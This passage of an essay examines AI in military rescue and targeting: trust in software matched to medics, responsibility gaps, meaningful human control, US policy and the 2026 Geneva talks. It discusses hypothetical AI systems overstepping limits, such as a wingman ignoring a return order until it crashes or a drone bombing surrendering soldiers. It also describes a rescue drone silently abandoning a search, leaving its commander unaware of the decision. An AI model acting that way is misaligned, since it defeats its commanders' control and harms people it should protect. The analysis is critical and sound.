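Researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Each participant saw decisions from software set to match them closely, software with no such setting and software set to differ from them, and rated how much they trusted each. The more closely the software matched them, the more they trusted it. When they had to choose between the matched software and the version with no setting, they chose the matched software 85 per cent of the time.

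Participants chose between two decision-makers, so the 85 per cent figure does not show how many would have preferred to keep the decision themselves. The match also correlated only modestly with trust, at 0.22 for a single priority and 0.23 for several, and so accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials with military medics in October 2025. The medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were assessing was an AI system, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, which should prevent their opinions of AI from affecting their answers. Dstl gave no findings when it described the trials in March 2026. The US programme has moved on to cybersecurity, according to Kitware.

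Closely matching the medic's priorities is good only if those priorities are good. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a demonstration in which software must choose whom to treat first, an injured thief or an injured person who tried to stop him. By default, it treats the thief first because his wounds are worse. When the user sets it to value "moral desert" highly, it treats the other person first.

On a battlefield, that setting could break the law. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first, so a medic may not treat a less badly hurt comrade before a dying enemy. A medic might trust software because it copied their loyalty to their own unit, even though that loyalty is a fault when deciding whom to treat first. On this point, the British trials compared patients with similar injuries, where medical need does not determine the order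 of treatment. A designer could restrict the software to following the medic's preferences in such ties.

Matching the personal safety setting to one person's attitude to danger makes sense only when that person is the one in danger. An uncrewed aircraft that copied a cautious medic would hang back even though it has no one on board to protect. If the software controlling a crewed helicopter copied a bold medic, it would risk the lives of people who might be more cautious.

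Software's decisions can favour some outcomes over others even if nobody sets its priorities. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examined how models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families sorted 1,248 versions of hospital emergency cases. Researchers inferred how heavily each model weighted missing a serious case against raising a false alarm. This balance varied substantially between models, and clinicians could not easily predict it. Telling a model which balance to use worked well for some of the more capable ones, but Claude models generally shifted less than instructed. An air force that asked a model to organise a rescue without stating its priorities would probably get a ranking, but might not know what it was based on.

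### Courage with nothing to lose

Gordon and Shughart were brave partly because they had so much to lose. Aristotle described courage as the right response to fear, above all the fear of death in battle, and distinguished it from the rashness of someone who fears too little. By that standard, Winfield's robot was not brave when it drove into a collision, because it had no fear and a damaged wheel made no difference to it.

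Someone could define courage by behaviour instead. A machine that keeps going towards a survivor under fire, and turns back only for good reasons, would then be acting as a brave pilot would, and that may be the only kind of courage the survivor needs. But under this definition, an engineer could double a drone's "courage" by halving the weight its software gives to the drone's survival. People admire courage in a person because they know how strong the urge to turn back is.

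A related question is whether a machine could do more than its duty. J. O. Urmson's *Saints and Heroes* (1958) gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. His act went beyond duty because the sacrifice was too great to demand, so nobody could have ordered him to do it or blamed him for not doing it.

If a drone could land on the grenade, its owner would normally have a duty to send it, because the sacrifice would be small. The same reasoning supports Rego's argument about wounded enemies. Uncrewed vehicles turn some rescues that used to be heroic into ordinary obligations for the people who own and command the vehicles.

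An AI pilot might still do more than its orders required. Suppose an AI wingman is ordered to leave when its fuel reaches a certain level, but stays over a survivor until it crashes. Unlike a human pilot, who would also be giving up their own life, the software would be giving up only the aircraft, which belongs to the air force and which another crew may need the next day. This looks more like generosity with someone else's property than self-sacrifice. If the air force wants its aircraft to stay in such cases, it can authorize this beforehand and accept the losses.

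This all assumes that the software has no interests. If a future system could suffer or care about its survival, destroying it would be a real sacrifice, and ordering it to its destruction would need justification. Nothing in public accounts of today's AI pilots suggests that they can do either.

A rescue by a machine may also lack something that survivors value. Goldfein still sends Scotch every 2 May to the units that helped save him, and some of his rescuers became close friends. The Apache crew could thank the Corsair's operator, but that person was never in the water with them. It would still be wrong to send a crew under fire so that a survivor has someone to thank.

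The harder case is a crew that volunteers for a rescue when an uncrewed aircraft is available but less likely to succeed. A human commander who lets them go may know them, and has to live with the result. If software made the decision, it could estimate the risk and check that the crew understood it. It could also refuse them. Commanders in Mogadishu refused Gordon and Shughart twice before approving their third request, and software might be less likely to change its answer.

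## Who answers for a choice the machine made

When the commanders in Mogadishu refused Gordon and Shughart's request to go to the downed pilot, and later approved it, everyone knew who had decided. If software had refused the request and the pilot had died, an inquiry might have struggled to name anyone responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that no person can fairly be blamed for a harm because a machine chose the act.

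The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper of that name. Matthias starts from the ordinary idea that people answer for an outcome only if they had some control over it, which includes knowing roughly what their actions would lead to. With a conventional machine, the maker answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But if a machine learns from experience and changes its own behaviour, neither can predict what it will do. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harm they do.

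Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who is to blame for this war crime.

If the programmers warned the air force that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, whoever chose to use it accepted the risk. A system that makes its own choices will also do things its programmers neither predicted nor wanted. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

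The commander is a more natural candidate, since officers already answer for shells and missiles that go astray. But a shell doesn't choose its victims, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less the commander's orders determine whom it kills. Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander.

The last candidate is the machine, but in Sparrow's view punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. Engineers could erase the software, but that would be a repair, and the families of the dead soldiers would probably not see it as justice.

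Sparrow believes that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that nobody can answer for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, so he opposes them even if they would make fewer mistakes than people.

### A mistaken attack and an abandoned search

Suppose a commander authorises an AI pilot to attack enemy fighters inside a block of sky for ten minutes, and it shoots down an air ambulance. The engineers had reported that the software occasionally misidentified small jets. The commander had checked the flight plans, but the ambulance had taken off in a hurry without filing one. Everyone was reasonably careful, and no person chose to fire at the ambulance.

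The gap here is narrower than Matthias's argument implies, because an AI pilot does not have to keep learning after it enters service. An air force can train the software, freeze it and test that exact version. Nobody could list everything the frozen version would do, but testers could estimate how often it mistook small jets for fighters, and someone would have to decide whether that error rate was acceptable.

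In a second case, an uncrewed aircraft is searching for a downed airman who has switched off his radio to hide from a patrol. The software estimates that he is probably dead and sends the aircraft to another survivor. The airman dies of his wounds two days later. Sparrow's reasoning about programmer, commander and machine applies again, and blame is even harder to assign. No rule sets how long to search, and if the log records only that the aircraft went on to its next task, the commander may never learn that the software made a decision.

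This gap is easier to close, however. A decision to abandon a search can often wait a few minutes, so the software could refer it to a person to confirm or reverse. That person would then answer for the choice. If an air force had a working radio link but left out this step, whoever approved the design would have to explain why.

People's decisions also cause deaths for which nobody is punished. After the two F-15 pilots shot down the Black Hawks in 1994, the only officer to face a court martial was a controller on the radar aircraft overseeing the area, and the court acquitted him. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. Sparrow could reply that in those cases a tribunal at least had people whose conduct it could judge. But the Vincennes payment shows that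 a state can compensate victims without finding a culprit, and a state could do the same for the passengers of the air ambulance.

### Tolerated risk and command

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths but deny that this makes the weapons wrong. They borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. A bridge may have to withstand storms up to a certain strength. The builders are at fault if a weaker storm destroys it, but perhaps nobody is if a far stronger one does, and people still think it right to build bridges.

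Suppose a regulator allows an AI pilot no more than two wrongful attacks in every 1,000 engagements. If the aircraft makes ten, the manufacturer or the testers are at fault. If a commander sends it into crowded airspace that nobody tested it for, the commander is at fault. If the limit was too lax, the regulator and the government are responsible. Only mistakes within a reasonable limit leave nobody to blame. For Simpson and Müller, the main question is then whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, which requires that it put civilians in no more danger than human forces would.

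This is a good answer to Sparrow in principle, though it is hard to apply. Unlike people who benefit from a bridge by crossing it, the passengers in the air ambulance gained nothing from the weapon. The comparison with human forces answers this objection only if someone has measured both error rates, and nobody has published such figures. A limit per engagement would also fail to protect civilians if commanders sent uncrewed aircraft into many more engagements. The approach suits rescue better, because aircrew could agree before a war to a policy on when a search should end.

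Johannes Himmelreich offers a different reply in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that Sparrow is wrong to assume that a commander lacks control over what an autonomous weapon does. An officer who can send the aircraft or keep it on the ground can influence whether the harm occurs, even if the software determines the details. Officers have similar control over soldiers, who make their own decisions, and people still hold officers responsible for what they order soldiers to do.

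The comparison with soldiers works less well in criminal law. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop them. This rule applies only if someone under their command committed a crime. Software cannot form a criminal intention, so when it bombs surrendering soldiers, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

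Morally, Himmelreich's reply is convincing when the commander could have foreseen the harm. An officer who knows that the software misidentifies small jets, and sends it where air ambulances fly, has knowingly put other people at risk. Officers with better information are also responsible for knowing more, much as Khachatryan expects wingmen to raise the standard of care. The reply is weaker when nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

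### The commander who set the weights

In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Omand holds accountable the "commander who set the weights." He considers this one of the best arguments for his proposal, because investigators could read a log of the weights and scores, but they can seldom reconstruct what a person was thinking in three seconds under fire.

In the example of the missile launcher beside the block of flats, the strike scored +0.9 under Commander A's weights, which nobody thought unreasonable, and the aircraft attacked. Now suppose the estimate of civilian harm was wrong because families from the next street had moved into the basement the night before, and the true figure was 1.0 instead of 0.5. With the correct figure, the same weights would have given a total of −1.6 and the aircraft would have held fire.

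Commander A should still have to explain the strike, help find out what went wrong and change the procedure. In that sense Omand is right that the commander is accountable. But blame is a separate matter, and the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them beforehand. If nobody could have known about the families, Commander A is no more to blame than an officer who ordered the same strike by hand.

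If the estimate had been correct and the weights had allowed for that many deaths, Omand's claim would be much stronger. The commander would have decided in advance that destroying such a launcher was worth about that many lives, and could not blame the software for acting on that decision.

Omand's claim does not cover what the software learns for itself. Suppose a trained network estimates how many people are in a building, and most of the occupied buildings in its training pictures had lit windows. It has learned to treat dark buildings as empty, although nobody told it to. In a city under blackout, it gives a full block of flats a civilian harm score of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.9. The total is therefore +2.9 instead of −1.1, and the aircraft attacks.

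The log would show sound weights and a low estimate of harm, but not the reason for the estimate. Commander A set neither the weights nor the estimate and may have had no way to discover the fault. But blackouts are common in wartime and the testers should have thought of them, so they or whoever approved their work would be the right people to question. A true gap in responsibility remains only if no reasonable test would have exposed the fault. Such faults are possible. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that the parts of a complex system can interact in ways that nobody programmed, which might lead to inaccurate targeting. After the first such accident, however, commanders and engineers could no longer claim they did not know of the risk.

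It may also be unclear which commander Omand means. A headquarters might set the weights in peacetime for hundreds of aircraft, and a pilot who never saw those weights might launch the attack. There is a real danger of blaming whichever officer is nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown is a plausible example. Omand's log would help prevent misplaced blame if it recorded who chose each weight, who approved the software and who sent the aircraft.

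### Control without a radio link

Many governments and campaigners think weapons must stay under meaningful human control, which means that people know enough about a weapon, and have enough influence over it, to answer for what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, turns this vague phrase into two conditions.

The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to destroy a launcher without killing civilians, the arrival of a bus should affect what the aircraft does. The second, tracing, is that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may justly blame them for its effects.

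Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot, and approval alone would not satisfy them. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready status did not anticipate what the software would do in response. Automation bias can also lead a supervisor to approve whatever the screen recommends.

Suppose a fighter pilot sends an uncrewed wingman to destroy a launcher on a bridge, and the enemy then jams the radio link. If a bus stops beside the launcher, the wingman can still satisfy the tracking condition, provided its cameras detect the bus and its software gives the passengers enough weight. But if a ceasefire begins four minutes after the link fails, the commander has an overwhelming reason not to attack, and nothing the wingman can see would reveal it. However good its judgement, the wingman then fails the condition because it doesn't respond to the reason that matters most.

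Designers can reduce this problem by making permission to attack expire. If the wingman may attack for only two minutes after losing contact, it will have turned back before the ceasefire. But an enemy could then protect the launcher by jamming the link for two minutes. A commander who extends the limit to 20 minutes to counter jamming accepts a greater risk that the wingman will attack after the reasons for doing so have gone, and should answer for that choice.

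Tracing doesn't depend on the radio. It is satisfied if the fighter pilot, or whoever approved the mission, knew how the wingman behaves out of contact and accepted responsibility for it. It fails if the pilot knew only which button to press and the engineers assumed that a pilot would always be in touch. A rescue aircraft out of contact raises similar problems, since it cannot learn that the survivor has reached friendly lines, but it will usually do less harm by continuing.

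The two conditions help identify what is missing, but they do not settle how much is enough. People disagree about which reasons are relevant and about how well a busy pilot needs to understand a trained network. Meeting the conditions also would not satisfy anyone who thinks killing by machine violates the victim's dignity regardless of who answers for it.

### What the Pentagon requires

The American rules refer to human "judgment" rather than "control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this wording from 2012 instead of making the policy clearer.

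The directive's detailed rules are more demanding. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Under that rule, the jammed wingman should turn back when its permission runs out. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. A weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended missions take it beyond what the officials approved.

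Some systems can skip this senior review, including supervised weapons that defend crewed or uncrewed aircraft against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects. The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, so it would not cover the rescue drone that gave up on the silent airman. That decision could lead to a death, yet the main American policy on autonomy in weapons does not specify who must approve software that makes it.

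The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum says that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but that passage concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties, so it does not settle who answers for a mistaken attack. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

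Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short deadline. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he asked how the revised policy would prevent friendly fire and whether the group developing these weapons had staff assigned to limiting civilian harm. In his letter, Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or overflights.

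Other documents point towards less human involvement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The doctrine also says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

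A policy also needs people to carry it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The office that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, unless somebody monitors the software in service, it will be hard to trace a mistake to a person who understood the system.

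Allied forces may not share the American standard. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three policy formulations used by Australia's coalition partners. If an American wingman fired on a target that an ally's software had identified, both countries could meet their own standards and still disagree about who should answer for the result.

### The compromise in Geneva

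International rules might settle some of this. The obvious forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that states have used to ban blinding lasers and restrict mines. Its 128 parties reached a compromise at a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, A News reported.

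Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reported that the seven wanted to agree a treaty within a year. Supporters argued that these weapons raise new legal problems and that the technology is advancing faster than diplomacy.

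The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would remove many of the cases that worried Matthias. The ban on targeting people would presumably stop an AI pilot from choosing to fire at the airman with the radio. It is less clear whether it would also protect a pilot inside an enemy fighter, because the target is the aircraft.

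Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and that diplomats accused it of deliberate obstruction, while the Americans sought a statement that everyone could accept. It says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, but also that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, so the European powers' position is uncertain.

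Some who resisted a new treaty said existing humanitarian law was sufficient. The United States has also argued in earlier talks that autonomous functions could reduce civilian harm, a view close to Arkin's. Existing law does cover attacks by an AI pilot, since distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon. But those duties do not determine who must understand the software or how long it may act after losing contact. States could write rules on both without banning every autonomous weapon.

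RBC-Ukraine had also reported in September that American and Russian delegates removed a requirement from a draft text that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The Pentagon says its policy is to keep humans in the loop, but it evidently did not want this requirement in an international text.

The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a treaty. Its parties last adopted a new binding protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars. Human Rights Watch complained that the compromise was "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). States that want a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty. If they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would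 not bind the air force that has ordered the uncrewed wingmen.
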